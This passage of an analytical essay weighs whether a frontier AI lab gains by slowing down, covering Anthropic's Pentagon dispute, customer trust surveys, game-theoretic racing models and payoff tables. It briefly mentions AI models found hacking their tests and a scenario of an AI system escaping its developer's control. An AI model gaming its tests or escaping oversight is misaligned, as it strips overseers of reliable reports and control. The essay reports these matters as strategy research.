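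These cases are at an early stage and may not end in penalties. A regulator has to examine several companies before it can tell how they differ, and a lab with good records may fare better than its rivals. But being investigated takes money and attention, and Anthropic has warned that the American investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

The investigations also give labs a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its hacking incidents by searching its own test runs. A lab that searched less thoroughly would have found fewer and had less to disclose. If only labs that disclose incidents are investigated, careful labs will be at a disadvantage. Laws that require every large developer to report incidents reduce this disadvantage, though a lab can still avoid having to report incidents by not searching for them.

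### What Anthropic gained by defying the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the clearest example of how customers respond when a lab gives up business on principle. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), it threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company refused, which would end Anthropic's federal contracts and stop companies that work with the government from working with it. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon.

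Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. On 1 March its daily American downloads rose 69% to about 186,000, while ChatGPT's rose 4% to about 312,000, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295%. According to a boycott site cited in Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*, 2.5 million people had pledged to leave ChatGPT. Some of them may not have left, and even if they all had, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its roughly 900 million users.

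Claude was already rising on Apple's list before the dispute. It was about 42nd in early February, according to KQ2, which also mentions product updates and a Super Bowl advertisement that attacked OpenAI. Anthropic told the research firm EMARKETER that the app had been in the top ten almost every day since 8 February, so the dispute probably took it only from near the top to first place. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* adds that ChatGPT still led on Android. Anthropic's growth among businesses is even harder to credit to the dispute. By March, 56% of organisations that bought generative AI used Anthropic, up from 29% a year earlier, but nearly all of that year came before the dispute.

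Most people kept using the assistant they already used. In June 2026 Claude was the main assistant of 7% of American AI users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini, according to a survey of 1,999 users (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). When YouGov (2026) asked recent AI users which tool they liked best, a similar share, 6.1%, chose Claude.

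The refusal also cost Anthropic little relative to its later revenue. The $200 million contract was worth a little over 1% of what the company brought in during the third quarter. The Pentagon stopped using Claude only in October, about two months later than planned, because so many Pentagon systems relied on it. By then a federal appeals court had declined to suspend the supply chain label, and Google, xAI and OpenAI had taken on more military work, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The same decision could have badly hurt a smaller company with more government customers.

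*Pathways to AGI* suggests that the surge in users lends credibility to Anthropic's claim that its principles and its market can align. That inference is reasonable for limits on use, but it doesn't extend to a slower pace. Digiday points out that in the same week, Anthropic dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee their safety, and new customers still arrived. They seem to have rewarded a public refusal that was easy to understand, while missing or ignoring the weakening of a promise about pace, and a slow strategy depends on promises of that kind.

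### What customers and staff reward

Zou's survey also measured what people would pay for. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary AI subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in their monthly price, in whether humans reviewed conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. From these choices Zou estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar affected the chance that someone would pick a plan. The value of a feature in dollars is then

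value = −(effect of the feature) / (effect of one extra dollar)

The most valuable feature was a guarantee that no humans would read conversations, worth $11.20 a month. People would pay more for privacy when the task was sensitive. No subscription offered a lower risk of catastrophe, so the experiment did not measure what people would pay for that. There is reason to expect they would pay much less, because a customer who buys privacy gets all of the benefit, while one who pays extra for a lab that is less likely to cause a disaster gets only a tiny share of a benefit that goes to everyone.

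The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about companies, which have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a lab risks losing customers to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

Business customers may have stronger reasons to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which companies that build products on an AI system bear some of the cost when it fails, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. This gives the system's developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among these companies generally increases that investment. The result is theoretical rather than drawn from sales data, and having several competing developers would complicate it. It also applies best to failures a business would notice, such as a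 leak of its data. A developer can prevent many of those through better testing without slowing its research.

People who have used Claude do trust it more. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Zou concludes that using Claude leads people to trust it. Some of the gap must exist because people who already trust a company are more likely to try its products. Still, among people who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, so a careful lab may have some advantage with customers who compare products closely.

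Staff can punish a company they think has gone too far. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google then let the contract expire, as *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts. In 2026 some OpenAI employees objected to their company's Pentagon deal. Both disputes were again about how customers would use AI. Nobody has measured whether a lab that develops models more slowly keeps its staff longer, and Amodei's recruiting story remains the best evidence that it might.

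A reputation for being careful can even attract protest. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its development of AGI. People who want a complete pause may see little difference between racing labs, even if one is more careful.

### When one company's accident hurts the others

The robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo are the most encouraging precedent for a careful lab. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

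Cruise's fall was a punishment for dishonesty as well as for moving too fast. California said that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the accident. A more honest company might have kept its permits or regained them sooner. Waymo suffered too. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco set fire to one of its cars, and the state briefly delayed its expansion. But regulators could suspend one company's permits without suspending the other's, and Waymo could point to its own driving record.

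The Comet and the Boeing 707 are weaker evidence that restraint is rewarded. The British Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers in 1952. Two of them broke up in the air in early 1954, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. Boeing's 707 entered service in October 1958, three weeks after a redesigned Comet began flying the Atlantic, and outsold it many times over. But Boeing had committed to its prototype in 1952, before either crash, so it had not waited out of caution. Its plane was also larger and faster, which gave airlines good commercial reasons to prefer it. The Comet does illustrate that an industry can recover from a terrible accident when investigators find a specific fault that other companies can fix.

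In nuclear power, an accident at one company has often hurt the whole industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators tightened the rules for every plant. The operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, since each now depended on the others' safety. The industry was already declining before the accident, as rising costs had led utilities to cancel many reactors. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 is a clearer case. The Onagawa plant, run by a different company, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre, but its builders had put it on higher ground and it shut down safely. It still did not restart until October 2024. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the disaster, though Fukushima's owner ran none of them.

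Blame stays with one company when investigators quickly find a cause that its rivals do not share, and when a regulator can act against that company alone. To avoid blame, rivals also need a safety record that outsiders could check before the accident. Blame spreads to them when the cause seems to lie in the technology itself, or when the harm is so great that people no longer want to rely on anyone's assurances.

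By these standards, a scandal over an AI product can resemble Cruise's accident. Grok flooded the internet with sexualised images and other labs' models had not, so much of the anger fell on Musk. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is more like a nuclear accident. The leading labs train their models in broadly similar ways, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their hacking incidents only nine days apart, so people could rightly conclude that the problem was common to the industry.

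Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a single developer's models, which gives it something like California's power over Cruise. The United States has no general licence for frontier AI that a regulator could revoke for one lab but not another. From 2028 the Illinois audits will help outsiders compare labs, but if a rival's model causes a disaster before then, a careful lab will have little independent evidence that its models are safer.

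## How rivals respond when one lab slows down

Because customers and voters do not reliably reward a slower pace, the case for slowing down depends heavily on how rivals respond. The pauses of 2026 were too short to settle that question, so most of the evidence comes from economic models and one experiment with volunteers.

### Why competition makes labs less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster leaves every team with nothing.

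How badly a team wants to win depends on its enmity toward rivals. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Capability can lie anywhere from 0 to μ with equal likelihood. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity, because it matters only if the AI works. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and with n teams that is one case in n. The gain and the cost balance when

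s = μ / (e × n)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, the risk disappears. It also falls as μ rises, because skill then decides the race and a team gains less by cutting corners.

More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams in this example know each other's capability. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. In its simplest form, the argument for a lagging lab to pause is that this lets the leader take more care. If the leader's nearest rival dropped out and the next was 0.6 behind, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6.

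The model shows why teams that all want a safe outcome can still produce a dangerous one. But in the model each team chooses its safety level only once, so none of them can react when another slows down.

### What a month's delay has to be worth

Gan models the choice of pace more directly. Three labs go through the takeoff period, and each decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Each also spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

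The danger is modeled as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. It comes from having a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research reduces the hazard from both sources. In the baseline, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64%. So a lab that takes longer will understand its models better when it reaches each level, but it will also spend more months exposed to each dangerous model.

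Gan combines these effects in V, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of the takeoff. (A total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 means 75%.) A racing lab accepts the extra month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

whereas a common rule for all labs makes the month worthwhile if V ≥ r. The symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of labs.
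- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later.
- π is the share of the labs' combined final value that goes only to the winner of the commercial race. Each lab keeps its part of the remainder whether it wins or not.
- κ is how much the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.

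The first condition comes from comparing what one of N evenly matched labs gains and loses by waiting an extra month. It gains V/N because only its own part of the danger falls. It loses r because its payoff comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of the prize falls. Waiting is worthwhile if V/N is at least the sum of those losses, and multiplying through by N gives the condition. Under a common rule, every lab waits the same month, so each gains the full V, keeps the same odds, and loses only r.

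Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a racing lab will wait only if a month's delay is worth at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, which is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the delay has to be worth only 0.25%. If its value is between those two figures, the labs would all gain by waiting together, but none will wait alone.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
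|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing for a prize that ignores speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The shared rule that suits the labs best is close to a ban on capability research. Under that rule, the takeoff still finishes within six years, because the labs' compute doubles every six months and even a tiny share devoted to capability research eventually becomes large. A rule that delayed the takeoff by no more than a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at almost 50%.

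Most of the pressure to race seems to come from the prize for speed. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the risk would fall by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule achieves. But that share depends on which change comes first. If each lab first had to count all the danger it caused, instead of a third, removing the prize for speed would account for only 39% of the reduction. The average over the two orders is about 65%.

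Gan also finds that the White House accord would not slow this race, because its audits leave each lab with as much to gain from speed. Even if every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%. The labs would respond to the lower risk by putting 75% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%.

### What one lab achieves alone

In Gan's model, rivals do slow down when one lab restrains itself a great deal, but not by much.

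| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if every lab did the same | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the modest improvement in the first row comes from the lab's own slowdown. Gan assumes that each lab causes a third of the danger, so a lab that almost stops removes almost a third of the total. That alone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 61%, even with both rivals at full speed. The rivals' slowdown cuts it by only about four more percentage points.

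A lab's restraint probably does not remove its share of the danger in this way. It would if each lab's models were about equally likely to escape control. But if the danger came mainly from the most capable model in existence, two equally advanced rivals would build that model almost as soon as they would have anyway, and the first lab's slowdown would reduce the danger only to the extent that they slowed down in response.

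The rivals may not slow down at all. When one lab falls back, the others are more likely to win the prize, and this affects them in two ways. Each has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But they now compete mostly with each other, so a head start may be worth more. For a small amount of restraint, Gan shows that rivals slow down if

Π / B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the value of the prize and B is what each lab keeps without it. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up. In the baseline, both sides equal 3, so a small slowdown by one lab changes nothing about the others' pace. With two labs, the right-hand side is 0 and the rival always slows a little. With four, it is 8. A lab with one close competitor therefore has better reason to expect a response than a lab in a crowded field.

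The baseline's 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and many people would find it far too high. When Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, the hurdle for a racing lab falls to 1.7% a month. That is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, which would cut the risk to 4%. If one lab adopted the common rule's pace and its rivals changed nothing, the risk would be about 19%, again assuming equal shares. The labs would still race faster than is good for them, but one lab acting alone could cut the risk by only about six percentage points, compared with fourteen in the baseline.

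These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the main inputs. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then picks the value of κ that produces that split. The 8.3% hurdle therefore follows from an assumption about how fast labs race and is not independent evidence of how strongly they compete.

The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes spending 50% of compute on capability research the labs' best choice. This is a problem because some of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts are shorter than that. If κ stays at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend 95% of their compute on capability research, the most the model allows. So the failed fit is no reason to think that labs would race less in a short takeoff.

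The case for delay depends most on whether safety research makes progress during it. If the labs learned nothing during the delay, the extra months would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, V would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause on similar grounds. Anyone who thinks today's models are still too weak to learn from should expect little from a slowdown, whether by one lab or by all of them.

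### What a delay costs the lab's own chances

Gan's formula for the prize can also show what a delay costs the lab itself if its rivals keep their pace. A lab that reaches the end of the takeoff in month T wins with probability

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

Only the gaps between arrival dates matter, so a level rival counts as 1. With κ at 0.075 per month, a lab 12 months behind counts as e^(−0.9), or about 0.41. Against two level rivals, its chance is 0.41 / 2.41, or about 17%.

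| Delay behind two level rivals | Chance of the prize, κ = 0.075 | Chance of the prize, κ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33% | 33% |
| **6 weeks** | 31% | 29% |
| **3 months** | 29% | 24% |
| **6 months** | 24% | 17% |
| **12 months** | 17% | 8% |

On these numbers, a pause like Anthropic's would lower the lab's chance of the prize by only two to four percentage points, even if the full six-week delay lasted to the end. In Gan's model, a lab that spent 25% of its compute on capability research throughout, instead of 50%, would arrive only about four months late, because its growing stock of compute would make up for much of the cut. Its chance of the prize would be about 27%.

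But these delays are measured at the end of the takeoff, and a delay now could grow before then. If AI research compounds, six weeks lost in 2026 might become six months by then, which would reduce the lab's chance to 24%, or to 17% with κ doubled. These figures are also for commercial leadership, which a lab can lose when customers switch to a better product. Control over the first superintelligent system would probably depend far more on finishing first, so a lab that cares mainly about influence should use a higher κ than one that cares mainly about sales.

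Copying, by contrast, weakens the incentive to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all of them equally. Gan shows that they would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Real labs publish late and keep their best work private, but the result still suggests that better defences against distillation give a leader more reason to race by protecting its advantage.

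### Racing even when AGI looks like a bad bet

A lab can want to race to build AGI even if it thinks both the world and the lab itself would be better off if nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

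Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 1,000 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 20% whoever builds it. The winner expects to gain 80 from the prize and lose 200 from the risk, for a total of −120, so every firm would prefer a world without AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm does better by joining the race, because a firm that stays out bears the same expected loss of 200 and has no chance at the prize.

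The 200 is included whether or not the firm joins, so it doesn't affect the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model of firms that fear a rival will act first. The firms deploy as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe would be.

The cancellation is complete only if the firm's choice doesn't change the chance of doom. If joining makes everyone hurry and raises that chance from 20% to 30%, it adds 100 to the firm's expected loss. The firm should then stay out, because the prize is worth at most 100. Anthropic argues that a careful lab instead lowers the danger by taking part, but every lab can believe it is the careful one even though they can't all be right.

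UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, reports a more hopeful result. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize or the restraint is large enough. The results may differ because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms move resources from speed into safety, while Gan holds safety at 5% and sends the spare compute to customers.

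The same research also suggests that a lab with less compute is not always safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In a market with few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because each firm can then work on safety as well as speed.

### When a rival would match a slowdown

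In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk of catastrophe as long as the more capable firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms risk losing everything, and the risk grows as the technology gets further ahead of safety. Because the risk depends only on the leader's capability, a firm that slows down reduces it only if its equally capable rival slows down too.

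Whether the rival follows depends on how the hazard compares with what each firm gains by racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm that races instead of keeping to the safety line moves faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm holds back while its rival races regardless, it gives up the full (1 − g)α.

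If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to the safety line together, because both do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between these two amounts, the firms may either race or hold back, and either outcome lasts once both expect it. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

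One of the examples has a hazard of 0.9, near the top of that range. A firm with a small lead slows to the safety line and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. When the danger is that high, a firm loses little by testing whether its rival will slow down, and it should try if it believes there is a fair chance the rival will.

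A leader already far beyond the safety line, however, prefers to race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose it to too much danger in the meantime. The chance to slow down by mutual restraint can therefore pass, which should worry anyone who thinks today's labs are already that far past the line. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms then give up less speed by staying safe. A lab that publishes its safety research therefore also makes it easier for its rivals to slow down.

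Restraint also depends on how soon rivals can see each other's progress. Labs use models internally before release, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's progress becomes visible. With g at 0.5, a firm that secretly raced during a six-month delay would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. In the middle range of hazard, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, and outside evaluators who follow internal progress can shorten it. At lower hazard the firms cannot sustain restraint even without a delay, while at higher hazard they can regardless of its length.

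This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams cannot respond to one another, so a leader that learns its rival is close can only cut its own precautions. When firms can respond, knowing that a rival has stopped gives them a reason to stop too. Real labs can respond, so openness probably helps on balance, though a leader that learns a rival is close behind could still hurry. An evaluator might avoid some of that harm by confirming a lab's pace without publishing how good its models are.

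Their other model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes stopping permanent, so each firm risks more by stopping alone. A firm that sees its rival stop can stop too, but if the signals of stopping are very noisy, the news arrives too late and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that the other is rational. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but rational firms almost certainly stop when it is high. A firm's reputation for keeping its word could therefore affect its rivals' pace, even if that reputation never wins it a customer.

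### An experiment on racing

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The study recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 finished, and the main statistical analysis covers 338. Each participant played a technology company competing with one rival.

In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe,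 up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it about 56% of the time. People's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

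That is a weak response to a large difference in danger. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Players still had a strong incentive to defect, because a single unsafe move against a rival who always played safe would win the whole prize.

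The more interesting findings come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after their hypotheses had failed. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Among players who were about level and had just played safe themselves, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This pattern held in every version of the analysis that tested for it.

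The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, players who were further behind tended to choose unsafe development more. But the effect was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It also seemed to disappear or reverse for players whose own last move had been unsafe. Because the study did not randomize players' earlier moves, neither pattern proves that a rival's move or a player's position caused the player's next move.

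If people do copy their rivals, restraint can spread just as recklessness can. Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies in a model of the game. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safely and then copy each other's last move. At 10% and 60%, players did better by starting with an unsafe move. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, although the volunteers responded to danger much less than the theory predicts.

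### How far two-player games speak for labs

The experiment resembles a real race in that one side's gain is the other's loss and nobody knows when it will end. But the players risked only a few pounds and could see each other's choices after every round. A lab can take months to learn what a rival has built. Its board, investors and staff may also disagree about how to respond, and it cannot switch strategies as easily as a player in an experiment.

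The risk was also different in the experiment, where a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. A catastrophe would hurt every lab, so each has less reason to avoid causing one, which would make labs more reckless than the volunteers. But each also has more reason to welcome a rival's restraint, which might make labs more willing to cooperate. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is stronger. The experiment also gave the whole prize to the leader, however narrow the lead, which probably encouraged more racing than a market where the runner-up keeps many of its customers.

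How rivals respond to a slowdown depends most on how many labs are competing. If there are only two, a lab can match its rival's slowdown without falling behind. With a third lab close behind, both would lose ground unless it slowed too, so each has to trust two competitors instead of one. For example, if OpenAI matched a pause by Anthropic, Google could still overtake them both.

Two-player games are therefore most relevant if Alberto is right that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. Each would have mainly one rival to watch, and both could slow down for a while before anyone else caught up. If five labs are within a few months of each other, the other four are much less likely to slow down when one does. By Gan's condition, they would follow a small slowdown only if the prize were worth more than 15 times what each lab keeps without it.

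## Comparing the two bets with numbers

Once a lab has estimated how likely each scenario is, it still has to weigh those probabilities against each strategy's payoffs. A payoff table lists a score for every combination of strategy and scenario. The lab also needs a rule for choosing a strategy, and different rules can lead to different choices.

### Break-even probabilities

Suppose a lab scores its influence over how AI is built and governed from 0 to 100, with illustrative scores. In the fast world, very capable AI arrives within a few years and customers adopt it. In the slow world, customers adopt AI slowly and the public turns hostile. The lab can choose the fast strategy, the slow strategy or a hedge, which gives up some gain in one world to limit the loss in the other.

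| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast strategy** | 60 | 20 |
| **Slow strategy** | 5 | 70 |
| **Hedge** | 45 | 50 |

If p is the chance of the fast world, the expected scores are

fast = 60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p

slow = 5p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 65p

hedge = 45p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 5p

The slow strategy and the hedge tie when 70 − 65p = 50 − 5p, which gives p = 1/3. The hedge and the fast strategy tie when 50 − 5p = 20 + 40p, which gives p = 2/3. So the slow strategy is best if the probability of the fast world is below 1/3, the fast strategy is best if it is above 2/3, and the hedge is best in between. At 50%, the hedge scores 47.5, the fast strategy 40 and the slow strategy 37.5.

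The table also shows the value of a perfect forecast. A lab that knew which world was coming would score 60 in one and 70 in the other, which averages 65 at even odds. That is 17.5 points more than the hedge. Without a hedge, the lab's best choice would score 40, so a perfect forecast would be worth 25 points. A good hedge therefore makes forecasting less valuable. Real forecasts are worth less than perfect ones because the lab has to order compute a year or two before it sees much of the evidence.

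### The largest regret and the weak hedge

A lab that doesn't trust its probabilities can compare regrets instead. A choice's regret in a given world is the difference between its score and the best score any choice gets in that world. Here the best scores are 60 in the fast world and 70 in the slow one.

| | Regret in the fast world | Regret in the slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
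| **Fast strategy** | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Slow strategy** | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| **Hedge** | 15 | 20 | 20 |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, in this case the hedge. It needs no probabilities, so it appeals to people who think nobody can estimate them.

Different decision rules can lead to different choices. In *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture on flood protection, Doss-Gollin (2026) applies six rules to the same three dikes and three forecasts of sea level. The medium dike is best by minimax regret, the high one by average score, and the low one by best possible outcome.

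A weaker hedge might score only 25 in the fast world and 35 in the slow one. Its expected score would be 35 − 10p, which is at most 35. The better of the other two strategies always has an expected score of at least 39, the value at which they tie when p is about 48%, so the weak hedge never has the highest expected score. But its regret is 35 in both worlds, while the other strategies have maximum regrets of 50 and 55, so it is still the minimax-regret choice. Even a lab that was 90% sure of the fast world would choose it under this rule, for an expected score of 26 instead of the 56 it would get by betting on fast.

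Even if the lab doesn't know how likely each world is, tossing a coin between the fast and slow strategies is better on average than choosing the weak hedge. The coin toss would average 32.5 in the fast world and 45 in the slow one, and each average is better than the weak hedge's score in that world.

The best defence of the weak hedge is that a coin toss between the two bets still leaves the lab with one extreme or the other. If a score below 25 would bankrupt the lab, it might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 25. It should then state that preference and either lower the table's scores for outcomes that would bankrupt it or set a minimum score that any strategy must meet. Doss-Gollin calls the choice of such a minimum a value judgement and warns that an option can do well on robustness tests without being the best choice in any scenario.

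Hedging by reflex means choosing the middle option because it feels prudent, without checking how much it gives up. In this table, a hedge is worth considering only if it scores more than 39 when the other two strategies tie. A score of 39 is about 60% of what a lab that knew the future would expect to score. The first hedge achieves 73% and the weak one 46%. A lab that funds both bets but does neither well may well have the weak hedge.

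People often argue for planning around short timelines by comparing regrets as well. They say that preparing too late for AGI does more harm than preparing too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) objects that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. The harm from preparing too early is easy to overlook because it is spread out and includes useful work that nobody did. In the payoff table, the losses from the two mistakes are nearly equal, 55 and 50, so the argument would need better evidence that one is much worse.

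### When both worlds arrive together

AI could also advance quickly while customers are slow to adopt it and the public is hostile. In this mixed world, suppose the fast strategy scores 40, because the lab is at the frontier but short of money and trust. The slow strategy scores 25 and the hedge scores 45. If the fast world has a 30% chance, the slow world 30% and the mixed world 40%, the expected scores are

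fast = 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 40

slow = 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.4 × 25 = 32.5

hedge = 0.3 × 45 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 45 = 46.5

The hedge wins because it is the best choice in the mixed world, which is also the most likely. Even the weak hedge would win if it also scored 45 in the mixed world, that world had more than a two-in-three chance, and the other two worlds were equally likely.

The earlier illustrative estimates of capability and uptake give different weights. The next table uses slow uptake as a stand-in for the slow world, omits the case where capability is slow and uptake is fast, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 100%.

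| Chance of fast capability | Fast strategy | Slow strategy | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 27 | 57 | 49 |
| **50%** | 36 | 41 | 47 |
| **75%** | 42 | 28 | 46 |

The fast strategy doesn't win even in the last row, because on those estimates fast capability comes with slow uptake more often than not. A lab that expects AGI soon should therefore also consider how soon customers will adopt it. But this result depends heavily on the fast strategy's score of 40 in the mixed world. If leads compound and the lab can survive on its savings, 55 might be a better score, and the fast strategy would then narrowly win the last row with 49.

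### The world's risk as the goal

A lab can gain influence while making the world safer or more dangerous, so the public needs a different table that measures the risk to the world. In Roger Dearnaley's example, the fast world has a 20% chance of a bad outcome if the careful lab is first and a 40% chance if any other lab is. Suppose the careful lab's chance of being first is 35% with the fast strategy, 25% with the hedge and 5% with the slow strategy. Each percentage point added to that chance lowers the world's risk by 0.2 points, so the risk is 33% with the fast strategy, 35% with the hedge and 39% with the slow one. On these numbers, the fast strategy is best for the world.

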